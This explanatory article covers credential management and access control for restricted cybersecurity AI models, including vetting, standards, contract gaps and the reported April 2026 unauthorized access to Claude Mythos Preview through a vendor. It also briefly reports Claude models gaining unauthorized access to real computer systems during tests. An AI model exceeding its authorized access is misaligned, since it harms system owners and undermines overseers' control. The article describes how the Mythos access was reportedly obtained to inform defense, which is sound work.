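# Access control and credential management for vetted users of restricted AI models

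## Restricted AI models, their vetted users and the credentials that admit them

A restricted AI model is a model, or a version of one with fewer refusals, that its developer offers only to approved users. The best-known examples of 2026 come from computer security, where a model that helps maintainers find flaws in their software can also help attackers find them. OpenAI offers such models through a program called Daybreak. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with a small group of organizations that secure critical software.

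Vetted users are people and organizations that have passed the developer's checks. They then gain access with a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof that a request comes from an approved user. It may be a passkey (a sign-in key that replaces a password), a session token (which keeps a user signed in) or an API key (a string of characters that a program sends when it calls the model). Access control consists of the rules and systems that tie credentials to permissions. It can fail, as the unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 showed.

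### Why developers do not rely on refusals alone

Public models also have safeguards, and OpenAI described two of them when it introduced trusted access. Models are trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing credentials, and automated filters called classifiers check for signs of an attack. OpenAI warned that both safeguards might hinder security professionals.

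The same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A safeguard based only on the text has to refuse both people or answer both. Asking users to explain themselves doesn't solve this, because anyone can claim to work in a vaccine laboratory. An attacker can also split a request that the model would refuse into several harmless-looking ones that it answers.

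Wybitul proposes checking users outside the conversation, with an identity document or a professional certificate, and giving sensitive answers only to those who pass. The paper does not test a working system, but it estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries. The effect on attackers would be larger, because clever wording would no longer be enough without a legitimate credential. A developer that restricts a model therefore relies less on the model's judgement and more on the handling of credentials, and a single leaked key can give access to someone who was never vetted.

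OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows side by side how its models' answers depend on the user's access. When asked for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a vulnerability that was already public, the default GPT-5.5 blocked the request or offered a harmless version scanner. For a user with trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It declined a further request to run the exploit against a live address, but the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack.

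By August, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI tested the new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on its own set of requests about advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a sign-in or chaining several exploits together, and published the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model on which GPT-5.6-Cyber is built, completed 1.5%. Sol still completed only 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, the program's lower tier, which removes the outside filters but leaves the model's trained refusals in place.

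These figures come from OpenAI's own test and measure how often the models comply with requests for attacks, whether or not the attacks would succeed. The two models are much closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on one benchmark at turning known flaws into working exploits, while Sol did better on a harder one under its standard limits and wrote fuller vulnerability reports. A stolen credential for GPT-5.6-Cyber is therefore valuable mainly because the model complies with requests for attacks.

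The restriction on its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, limits access to extra ability as well as extra willingness. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced the model on November 5, 2026, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives its score on the first of those benchmarks as 48.5%, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity, a threshold GPT-5.6-Cyber did not reach, and at first opened it only to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the upper tier.

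A developer can also let people benefit from a restricted model without giving them access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a user can steer the model. Anthropic therefore runs Mythos 5 behind products that return only a finished result, such as a suggested patch, and offers the public a related model, Claude Fable 5, that blocks cyber work with both defensive and offensive uses. Customers of a product built on Mythos 5 don't need a credential for the model, but the company that builds the product does, and it may use that credential to serve many customers.

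### Who the vetted users are

Enterprise partners are the largest customers of these programs. The developer checks the organization, and the organization's administrators then choose which employees get access, so the developer does not see much of the vetting of individuals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* limits the administrators' choice. Its tier for offensive testing, Red Team Access, allows up to 75 approved users per organization, and the tier for testing systems such as power grids allows up to 25. Both tiers are open only to members of the team named in the application. A company that relies on an outside testing firm cannot add the firm's staff, because the firm has to apply for itself.

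Individual researchers include independent specialists, maintainers of open-source software and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Anthropic admits them only to its lowest tier, Defense Access, and each approval covers one person. They have no employer's security department to protect them, so the security of their accounts depends on their own habits and equipment.

Trusted testers try a model, often before its release. OpenAI gave a group of customers early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. The technology chief of one of them, the security firm SpecterOps, reported that the model finished in under a day work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks. Outside evaluators are testers with the narrower job of measuring what a model can do or whether its safeguards hold. Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, did this kind of testing with OpenAI in a controlled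 laboratory, with requests that ranged from mapping a network to unauthorized actions on devices. An evaluator's traffic resembles an attacker's by design, so it is hard to monitor with the usual alarms.

The developer's contractors get access to models through their work for the developer, not through a customer program, so the program's application forms and seat limits don't restrict them. A customer's own contractors are covered by the customer's approval. For instance, OpenAI's terms for government customers let outside firms use the models only to support the approved government work.

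### The vocabulary of access control

The terms below come from ordinary computer security and apply unchanged to a restricted model.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Establishing which account or program a request comes from | A researcher signs in with a passkey, and the service recognizes the account. |
| Authorization | Deciding what that account or program may do | The account may use GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-5.6-Cyber. |
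| Bearer credential | A credential that works for whoever holds it | An API key in a group chat works for everyone who reads the chat. |
| Device-bound credential | A credential that works only with a secret that cannot leave one device | A thief who copies every file on a laptop still lacks the passkey on its owner's hardware key. |
| Credential lifetime | The time from issue to automatic expiry | Until December 15, 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access accepts only API keys that expire within seven days. |
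| Rotation | Replacing a credential and disabling the old one | A team creates a new key every Monday and switches off the previous one. |
| Revocation | Disabling a credential or an approval before it would have expired | A firm disables a tester's key on the day the tester resigns. |
| Audit log | A record of who did what and when, for later review | An entry shows that a certain key called a certain model at 2:10 a.m. |

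Lifetime, rotation and revocation all affect the exposure window, the time during which an unauthorized person can use a credential. If someone steals a seven-day key two days after it is issued, the window is at most five days, and revoking the key can shorten the window.

### The path of one request

Companies pay penetration testers to attack the companies' own systems. For a tester whose firm wants GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes most of the steps to getting access.

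Vetting starts with identity proofing, the check that an account belongs to a particular real person or organization. A firm that applies fills in a form, and the verification company Persona emails the contact listed on it to confirm the business. Anthropic asks organizations for their legal name, address and registration number, and asks individuals for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An impostor can steal an identity at this point, for example by using the registration details of a real company that doesn't know about the application. If the contact address is wrong, the confirmation email can also go to the wrong person.

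Approval is a separate decision from identity verification, because confirming who applicants are doesn't show that their purpose is good. OpenAI considers the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant can improve security for others. Anthropic asks testing firms for evidence that they do this work, such as a recent credit for a published vulnerability or a testing accreditation. Applicants can lie about their purpose, and honest answers go out of date when staff and projects change.

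Even after approval, Daybreak stays off until an owner at the firm enables it for chosen users or for a project, which holds one team's API work. If the owner picks too broad a group, colleagues who don't need the model get access to it. On Anthropic's Team plans, access applies to every user, so an owner can't limit it to a chosen group.

The tester then signs in, either directly or through single sign-on (SSO), where one identity system run by the firm gives access to many services. A fake sign-in page can capture a password but not a hardware-backed passkey, although the tester can still hand the device to a friend. With SSO, the model's security also depends on how well the firm manages its accounts. If nobody closes a former employee's account, it still gives access to the model.

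After a user signs in, the browser holds a session token so that they don't have to sign in again for every question. A program that calls the model sends an API key instead. Both are usually bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them, so malware that copies the token gets in without the passkey. In one demonstration that OpenAI published in August, the prompt requested a macOS tool to decrypt Chrome's cookies, where websites commonly keep session tokens. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the tool, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both settings of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. API keys leak more simply, when a programmer accidentally publishes code that contains one or sends one to a colleague.

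When a request arrives, the key must belong to a project with Daybreak switched on, the firm's approval must include the model, and the request must name the right tier. Most mistakes are safe, because a key from the wrong project or a missing setting leaves the tester with an error or the ordinary refusals. The dangerous mistake is to enable a project that also carries traffic from the firm's customers, who then get reduced refusals without being vetted. Partly for this reason, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets an organization enable the default project or workspace. OpenAI tells owners to allow up to about 15 minutes for a change to a project to take effect. If the same delay applies when an owner switches access off, an intruder could keep using the model for that long after being discovered.

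The model may still refuse the tester's request. If it produces an exploit, the tester has a file that anyone can copy, and revoking the tester's access won't get it back. A model working as an agent runs commands by itself, so loose permissions can also let it act on systems outside the job. OpenAI advises customers to specify the authorized systems and enforce those limits in the agent's settings.

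The last step is the log entry, which ties the request to an account or a key. If four people share a key, the log records them as one user. The rest of the entry's contents depend on the contract. Under Zero Data Retention (ZDR), the developer does not keep prompts and responses after processing, so an investigator may later find that a request took place but be unable to read it. Switching on Daybreak does not change a project's retention settings, so a firm has to check them separately.

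### Theft, sharing and misuse

Theft means an outsider takes a credential without the approved user's consent. Sharing means an approved user lends a credential, or sells its use, to someone the approval does not cover. Misuse means an approved user signs in properly and then does something the approval does not cover, such as attacking a company that never agreed to a test. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a different problem from using a hosted model without permission, because the thief can run the model on other machines without a credential, and revoking access has no effect there.

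OpenAI's contract for organizations in its program forbids them to share or sell access, makes them responsible for everything that happens under their credentials, and requires them to notify OpenAI immediately of any suspected unauthorized use. It also lets OpenAI suspend a customer for whatever reason the company thinks necessary.

Technical defenses work better against theft than against sharing or misuse. A device-bound credential is hard to steal remotely. It also makes sharing less convenient, since the lender has to hand over the device or sign in for the borrower, but it doesn't prevent misuse by the approved user. Short-lived credentials cut off a thief, and eventually a borrower, but a dishonest approved user still receives a new credential when the old one expires. To counter misuse, the developer has to rely on careful approval, limits on what the model will do and monitoring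 of how people use it. The safeguards that Help Net Security lists for GPT-6 Cyber include both protections against stolen credentials and monitoring for actions outside the user's authorization.

Theft, sharing and misuse are harder to tell apart afterwards than to define, because each can appear in a log as a valid credential calling a model it was entitled to call. The duty to notify helps mostly with theft, because the victim wants the key disabled. Someone who lent a key has reason to keep quiet, or to report it as stolen once questions begin. A contractor who explores a model out of private curiosity has misused access, and one who passes a login to friends has shared it. The friends are unauthorized users, even though nobody stole anything and no password check failed.

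## What ordinary security standards and supplier contracts require

Banks, government agencies and software companies have dealt for decades with stolen passwords, accounts left open after people leave their jobs, and logs that don't identify anyone. Their security standards give a baseline for judging how developers control access to restricted models. Two of these standards come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security rules for US federal agencies. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover how people sign in over a network. Its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) catalogues safeguards for a whole organization, and an August 2025 update left its requirements for accounts, credentials and log retention unchanged. Companies that handle payment cards follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment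 Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Version 4.0.1 was still the published version when the council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) invited comments on it from June 3 to July 20, 2026, as a first step toward the next version.

None of these documents sets rules for access to AI models, so applying them to a restricted model takes some interpretation. A developer can also write similar rules into its supplier contracts. OpenAI has published one example, its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), which apply to companies that provide it with goods, services or software.

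### Signing in and staying signed in

NIST sorts sign-ins into three assurance levels by how hard they are for an impostor to pass. Level 1 accepts a single factor, such as a password. Level 2 requires two different factors, such as a password and a code from a phone. Level 3 requires a cryptographic key that cannot leave its hardware and a second factor, such as a PIN or a fingerprint.

Level 3 also requires resistance to phishing. A fake sign-in page can pass a texted code to the real site as easily as a password, but a passkey works only with the site that registered it. Level 2 services must offer a phishing-resistant option, though users can choose a weaker one. NIST tells federal agencies, however, to require phishing-resistant sign-in from their staff, contractors and partners. NIST has also stopped accepting a method in which users compare two codes and tap to approve. Attackers had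 learned to send repeated requests until a tired user approved one.

Many passkeys sync between a person's phone and laptop, which is convenient but requires the key to leave the device. NIST therefore excludes synced passkeys from level 3, though hardware-backed passkeys can qualify.

The levels also limit how long a user can stay signed in. A level 1 service should ask for a new sign-in at least every 30 days. A level 2 service should ask after 24 hours, or after one hour without activity. A level 3 service must ask after 12 hours, and should ask after 15 minutes without activity. After an idle timeout, a level 2 user can resume with a password or fingerprint, but a level 3 user has to repeat the full sign-in.

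The inactivity limit stops a passer-by who finds an unattended computer. It does little against a thief who has copied a session token and keeps the session active, so the overall limit is needed to end that session. Neither limit affects an API key, because a program that sends a key never opens a session of this kind. A testing firm could require level 3 from every employee who uses a restricted model in a browser and still run its automated tests with a key that never expires.

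NIST allows step-up authentication, in which a user signs in at a lower level and authenticates at a higher one before a sensitive action. A developer could use this to admit a customer to its ordinary models at level 2 and ask for a hardware key before turning on reduced refusals. A service may also react to warning signs, such as a sign-in from an unexpected place, but NIST does not let it count the absence of warning signs as an authentication factor.

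NIST's levels protect against theft of a credential. NIST says they are not meant to stop users who willingly give their secrets to someone else, and that "very few technical controls" can detect and prevent such sharing.

### Managing accounts and removing leavers

The NIST catalogue contains the rules for what happens to an account after its creation. Most of them have a blank where a figure such as "24 hours" would go, and each organization fills in its own. NIST explains that the right values depend on laws, policies and how much risk an organization can accept. Agencies then publish their own versions. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Access Control (AC) Standard* (2025), for example, adds the department's values to NIST's text. This flexibility is sensible for a catalogue that has to suit both a public website and a weapons system. However, a developer's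 statement that it follows the catalogue is little evidence of how quickly it acts, since one company can allow an hour for closing a leaver's account and another a month, and both can comply.

NIST's control for accounts, AC-2, requires an organization to name an account manager, specify who may use the accounts and with what privileges, and have someone approve each new account. The organization must also monitor how people use the accounts and review them at intervals. It must tell the account manager when a user leaves or changes jobs, when an account is no longer needed, and when a person's need to know changes. For restricted models, the change in need to know may be the easiest to miss. A tester who finishes an evaluation and moves to other work at the same firm hasn't left, so the personnel department has no reason to notify anyone.

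When someone leaves a group that shares an account, the organization has to change the shared credential, because the former member may remember or have copied it. NIST lists shared accounts among the types that organizations may want to ban, since no one can tell from the log who acted.

NIST also offers optional additions for systems that need more protection, and several of them would suit a restricted model:

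- The system disables temporary accounts automatically after a set period, so that removal doesn't wait until an administrator finds the time.
- The organization limits an account to certain hours, days or lengths of use, and an alarm reports use outside them.
- A change in privileges takes effect at once, without waiting for the user to end the session and start a new one.
- The organization disables a person's accounts within a set time of discovering reliable evidence that the person intends harm, or that an adversary will cause harm through that person.

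Changing privileges immediately is especially useful for a model. If a system checks permissions only at sign-in, a user may be able to keep working after an administrator withdraws their approval, until the session token expires.

Another control, IA-5, covers credentials. An organization must verify the recipient's identity when it first issues a credential, and have procedures for lost, stolen and damaged ones. It must also replace credentials after a period set for each type or when certain events occur. If a system does not reliably separate sensitive material from the rest, an optional enhancement calls for protecting each credential according to the most sensitive material it gives access to. By that reasoning, an API key that reaches both a public model and a restricted one should be protected as a key to the restricted one, even if the firm uses it almost entirely for the public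 model.

The same controls apply to outsiders. NIST requires a system to identify each outside user individually and suggests marking contractors' accounts so that colleagues know whom they are dealing with. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the payment card standard PCI DSS requires multi-factor sign-in for all access to systems that hold card data, including access by third parties.

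### Accounts that belong to programs

Companies also create accounts for software, such as a script that copies records into a database every night. These accounts are attractive to thieves. The PCI Security Standards Council notes that they often have wider access than a normal user's account, and that changing their passwords after a suspected leak can be difficult. Every program that uses the old password needs the new one, and any program that is missed stops working.

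PCI DSS first addresses people who sign in with an account meant for a program. A company must prevent this except in unusual circumstances, and then allow it only for as long as those circumstances last. It must record a business reason, get management's approval and confirm the person's identity. It must also be able to attribute every action to an individual, because the log would otherwise show only the program's account.

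If a person could sign in with one of these accounts, the standard also bans storing its password in scripts, configuration files or the company's own source code, because anyone who gets a copy of the code also gets the password.

Under the standard, a company must change the passwords of program accounts whenever it suspects a leak, and also at regular intervals. The company sets the interval through its own risk analysis, which should consider factors such as where it stores the password, how many people can access it and how often staff leave. The council suggests considering a change at least once a year and a length of at least 15 characters. It accepts a longer interval for a stronger password, such as one with 36 mixed characters.

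These rules were recommendations until March 31, 2025, and have been mandatory since. They refer to passwords, but the reasons for keeping a password out of source code and knowing who has access to it also apply to an API key for a restricted model. Although the key is usually a long random string that no one uses to sign in to an account, it does the same job as a program's password.

### What goes into a log and how long it stays

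Control AU-3 in the NIST catalogue requires each log entry to establish what happened, when and where, its source, its outcome, and which people or programs were involved. The identity company Avatier gives a nearly identical list for PCI DSS, adding the data or resource affected. An investigator can use such entries to establish that a certain account tried and failed to open a certain file from a certain network address.

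Neither list requires the log to record what the user typed. For a file server this hardly matters, because the file name and the action show most of what the user did. But two requests to a model can produce identical log entries even when one asks for a patch and the other for a working attack. NIST mentions logging users' inputs mainly as a privacy risk. The closest thing in its catalogue to reading prompts is an optional control for analyzing the full text of administrators' commands, including their parameters, on a separate system.

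An administrator who misuses a system may also be able to delete the logs that record the misuse, so NIST requires organizations to guard logs against unauthorized changes and to raise an alarm if they find any. Organizations can go further and store logs on a separate system, give most administrators read-only access to them, or require two people to approve a deletion. They also have to decide what happens when logging fails. One option is to shut the system down, which prevents unobserved use but also stops honest users from working.

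NIST again lets the organization decide how long to keep logs, provided that they last long enough to support later investigations. PCI DSS requires companies to keep logs for at least 12 months, with at least three months immediately available, according to Avatier. A long retention period helps because an organization may learn of an intrusion months after it began. Having recent logs immediately available saves investigators from restoring archives while the intruder may still be active.

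NIST also requires organizations to review their logs regularly for unusual activity, at a frequency they choose, and to increase that review when credible information suggests that the risk has changed.

### The debate over scheduled password changes

Many companies used to make their staff change passwords every few months, and some still do, to limit how long a thief can use a stolen password without being noticed. PCI DSS keeps this rule, for the same stated reason, where a password is the only authentication factor. WithPCI's *8.3.9 If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor* reproduces the requirement, under which a company must either change such passwords at least every 90 days or continuously analyze the security of its accounts and adjust their access in real time.

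NIST takes the opposite position on passwords that people use to sign in. A service must not require periodic changes, but it must force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

The usual argument against scheduled password changes is that users respond with small, predictable edits. *On PCI DSS v4 and Passwords*, a post by the blogger gerardopapyri, gives the example of a user who changes "MyPassword^" to "MyPassword1^". A thief who knows the old password can find the new one in a few guesses, so the change inconveniences staff and adds very little security. The post refers to several years of research, but a personal blog is weak support for a general claim about users. The mechanism is still plausible, and it explains why NIST focuses instead on length and screening. It requires a password that serves as the only factor to have at least 15 characters, and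 it requires the service to reject any password on a list of common and previously stolen ones.

PCI DSS drops the 90-day rule when sign-in requires a second factor, because a stolen password is then not enough to get in. The two standards still conflict where a password is the only factor and the company changes passwords on a fixed schedule. A company that has to satisfy both can add a second factor or choose the continuous analysis, and either would probably protect it better than making users change their passwords again.

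NIST's rule against scheduled password changes should not extend to API keys. The main argument for the rule is that people alter their passwords in predictable ways, but a computer generates each key at random, so an old key doesn't help an attacker guess the new one. The case for scheduled replacement may also be stronger for bearer keys, because a thief can copy one without leaving a trace and use it sparingly enough to blend in with the owner's traffic. Replacement on evidence of compromise works only if somebody finds the evidence. For program accounts, PCI DSS requires replacement both on a schedule and when compromise is suspected. Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys for Defense Access applies the same idea with a much shorter interval.

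Scheduled rotation does not stop a thief who still has access to the place where a firm stores its keys. Malware running on that server, or a dishonest employee who can read the store, can collect the new key too. Frequent rotation by hand also creates work and encourages shortcuts, such as emailing the new key to everyone who might need it. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends password vaults and similar tools, which can reduce this problem by delivering credentials directly to programs. How much a firm gains from rotation depends on how likely it is to notice a theft and whether the thief can still get in the same way.

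### What OpenAI requires of its suppliers

OpenAI sets time limits for its suppliers in several places where NIST leaves them open. A supplier must disable a person's credentials within one business day of a transfer or departure. It must review who has access at least every quarter, to catch accounts that the daily process missed. It must also report any actual or suspected security incident to OpenAI in writing within 48 hours of becoming aware of it, partly because OpenAI may in turn have to notify regulators and the people affected.

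The supplier's staff must sign in through single sign-on with more than one factor, so the firm can cut off a departing employee's access in one place. The supplier must also verify who is asking before it resets a password or issues a temporary one. Otherwise, a stranger could get in by calling the help desk and claiming to have lost a phone.

The supplier must also log every privileged action (one that requires administrator powers) and link it to a named individual. Administrators can create accounts, grant access and change settings, so a log that records only "admin" would not show who was responsible for the most damaging events. The supplier must give OpenAI its audit logs on request. It must replace encryption keys, which protect stored data, at least annually or when it suspects a compromise.

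Suppliers often subcontract work. OpenAI requires them to assess each subcontractor's security before it starts and to sign a written agreement with it that is at least as strict as OpenAI's own terms. Otherwise, a supplier could pass OpenAI's data to a firm with weaker security. OpenAI can inspect a supplier's records and facilities, with reasonable notice, until a year after the agreement ends.

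The table compares these terms with the standards.

| Subject | NIST and PCI DSS | OpenAI's terms for suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of a sign-in | NIST: 30 days at level 1; 24 hours at level 2, or 1 hour idle; 12 hours at level 3, or 15 minutes idle | No figure |
| Rotation | NIST: no scheduled changes of users' passwords, but a forced change on evidence of compromise. PCI DSS: every 90 days where a password is the only factor, unless the company analyzes accounts continuously; for program accounts, an interval based on risk | Encryption keys at least annually and on suspected compromise; no schedule for passwords or API keys |
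| Removal of leavers | NIST: the organization sets the deadline | One business day |
| Access review | NIST: the organization sets the frequency | At least quarterly |
| Log content | NIST: event, time, place, source, outcome and identity. PCI DSS: much the same, plus the affected data or resource | Privileged actions linked to a named individual |
| Log retention | NIST: the organization sets the period. PCI DSS: 12 months, with 3 immediately available | One year for logs from intrusion-detection systems |

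OpenAI is less specific about its own conduct. It promises customers, in the security measures attached to its services agreement, that it has procedures for "promptly" revoking departing employees' access and that it carries out "periodic" access audits, but it gives no figure for either. OpenAI may well act faster than it requires its suppliers to, but a customer could not use that text to hold it to one business day.

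### Applying the contract to a contractor who evaluates a model

A contractor's access played a part in the unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose OpenAI hires a contractor to test how well an unreleased model can attack computer networks. OpenAI runs the model on its own servers. It gives accounts to eight testers and one API key to the contractor for automated tests.

The rules about people fit this arrangement well because they apply whether the testers handle documents or a model. The firm must verify its testers' identities, run background checks where the law allows and bind them to confidentiality. It may not use staff in countries under comprehensive US sanctions or in regions with active armed conflict. OpenAI can also run its own security checks on the testers.

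The deadline for revoking leavers' access is harder to apply. If the testers reach the model through the firm's single sign-on, disabling a person's company account also shuts off the model. If OpenAI issued separate accounts, the firm may have to ask OpenAI to close one, and the terms don't set out a procedure for that. They do require the firm to keep a current list of everyone with access to "Systems", but that word is defined as the systems that the supplier and its subprocessors use to handle OpenAI's data, which doesn't clearly include a model on OpenAI's own servers. A departing tester may also have a copy of the shared API key. The NIST catalogue calls for replacing a shared credential in this situation. OpenAI's terms require the firm to revoke credentials when someone leaves but don't mention shared ones.

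A six-week evaluation can begin and end between two quarterly reviews, so an account that should have closed in the second week may still be open when the work is over. The terms also don't limit how long an API key remains valid. They require the firm to replace encryption keys annually, but for API keys it needs only a procedure for reporting and revoking compromised ones.

The rule about named individuals also applies only to privileged actions, and the terms associate privilege with administrator accounts. A tester who asks the model to write an exploit is an ordinary user in this sense, however dangerous the request. The firm could send the work of all eight testers through its one API key without clearly breaking this rule, and OpenAI would see only the key. However, a more general clause requires audit records that allow the investigation of unauthorized activity, and OpenAI could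 argue that a shared key defeats that clause's purpose.

Whether the terms treat misuse of a model as a security incident depends on what goes wrong. Under their definition, an incident occurs when "OpenAI Data" in the systems of the supplier or its subprocessors is accessed, used, disclosed, altered or destroyed without authorization, or is disrupted. "OpenAI Data" means information that the supplier received or collected from OpenAI, or on OpenAI's behalf, in connection with its work.

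The definitions cover the case where malware steals the API key from a tester's laptop. The key is information the firm received from OpenAI for the job, and the theft took place on the firm's own equipment. The 48-hour clock starts when the firm becomes aware of the theft. The definitions would also cover the theft of a copy of the model's weights if OpenAI had delivered one, since the weights would also be information the firm had received.

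If a tester reads the key out to a friend over the phone, the answer is still probably yes, because the tester has disclosed OpenAI's data and the definition of "Systems" includes personnel as well as machines. But the incident is then the disclosure of the key. The friend's later use of the model takes place on the friend's computer and OpenAI's servers, which are outside the supplier's systems. A firm that read the terms narrowly could report the leaked key without mentioning that the friend had used an unreleased model for a month.

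The definitions are weakest when an approved tester signs in normally and uses the model for a private purpose, such as looking for flaws in a former employer's network. No information has leaked from the firm, and no outsider has gained access. The model runs on OpenAI's servers, so the firm has not received it. The model's answers do come from OpenAI, but it is doubtful, though arguable, that answers to a private request arrive "in connection with" the firm's work. This is a serious gap for a restricted model, because the ability to get such answers is what needs protection, and a tester can abuse it without taking any of OpenAI's existing data.

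The *Supplier Security Measures* are only one part of a supplier's agreement with OpenAI. The rest may forbid private use of a model or sharing of access, and an agreement for this kind of evaluation would be an obvious place for such a ban. The ban would make the tester's conduct a breach of contract, but it would not by itself start the 48-hour period, which depends on the definition of an incident.

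Subcontracting can delay notification further. If the evaluation firm hires a specialist in industrial control systems, it has to impose terms at least as strict as OpenAI's. A 48-hour reporting limit would satisfy that rule. The specialist could take two days to tell the firm, and the firm, only then aware of the problem, could take two more to tell OpenAI. A developer that wanted to hear sooner would have to require subcontractors to report to it directly.

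OpenAI requires organizations in its cyber program to report any suspected unauthorized use immediately, and similar wording would close much of the gap. The duty applies to any such use of the model, regardless of what happened to the data or where the user was. If the evaluation firm's agreement had the same clause, the firm would have to report the friend's conversations as well as the leaked key. It would also have to report the tester's private search for flaws if the contract limited authorized use to the evaluation.

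## The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

In April 2026, a private online group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available to only about 50 organizations. Bloomberg first reported the incident two weeks after the model's launch, and most public information about the case comes from its article. The reported method was simple, and several ordinary security controls would probably have had no effect on it.

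### Project Glasswing's access arrangement

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that before releasing models of this class widely, the company wanted safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Over a few weeks, it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

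Glasswing gave organizations access to the model for defensive use. Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) noted that no full list was public and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical infrastructure in the United States, reportedly had no access.

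Partners could use the model through Anthropic's API or through cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This suits companies that already buy computing from one of these cloud providers, but all four services have to enforce the same approvals, and a revocation has to take effect on every service the user can reach.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people across the fifty partner organizations probably had access. He considered a leak nearly inevitable. His figure is an estimate, but it is plausible for companies of this size.

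However, the group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's outside vendors rather than a Glasswing partner. Anthropic works with a small number of these vendors to develop its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. They get access through their contracts with Anthropic, so the incident is weak evidence about how well Anthropic vetted the Glasswing partners.

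### From the launch to the news report

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on April 21, relied on an unnamed person and on documentation Bloomberg had viewed. According to the person, a handful of users in a private forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

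Anthropic responded the same day, telling the news agency AFP that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one of its "third-party vendor environments" (AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model*, 2026). It also said it had found no evidence that the activity extended beyond its vendors or affected its own systems (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, April 22). Anthropic did not name the vendor.

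It is less clear when the access ended. On April 23, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in Fortune that the group still had access, but the article cited Bloomberg for this, so it may describe the situation two days earlier. On April 24, SecurityWeek's *In Other News* reported that Anthropic had since restricted access to the portal the group had used, but gave no source or date for the restriction. If that report is right and use began on April 7, the exposure lasted between 14 and 17 days.

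The starting date is also somewhat uncertain. *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model* (Doyle, 2026) describes many failed attempts after the model's debut before the group got in through a vendor. That is consistent with access on launch day only if the attempts took hours rather than days. However, Anthropic said on April 7 that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so the same method might have worked before the launch for anyone who tried it.

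Anthropic appears not to have published any findings from its investigation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) announced about 150 new partners, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. It did not describe those requirements or mention the April incident. The October 6 update, which moved existing Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier of the Cyber Verification Program, did neither.

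Anthropic's security post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) responded to separate events in which Claude models themselves gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic traced three of those incidents to a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment. Nothing connects them to the Discord group, but they are further evidence that a developer's evaluation suppliers need close attention.

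### How the group reportedly got in

According to the Bloomberg article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group met in a private Discord channel and looked for information about unreleased models, using bots to search public websites for details that Anthropic and other developers had left exposed. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use models and software for that purpose.

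The group then guessed where Mythos Preview was located online, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. Details of that format had come out in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI and works with several leading developers.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that programs use to call models from different companies. The hacking group Lapsus$ allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Lawsuits followed, and Meta paused its work with Mercor. None of the reports claims that the stolen data included a password or key for Mythos Preview, but the data reportedly made the model easier to find.

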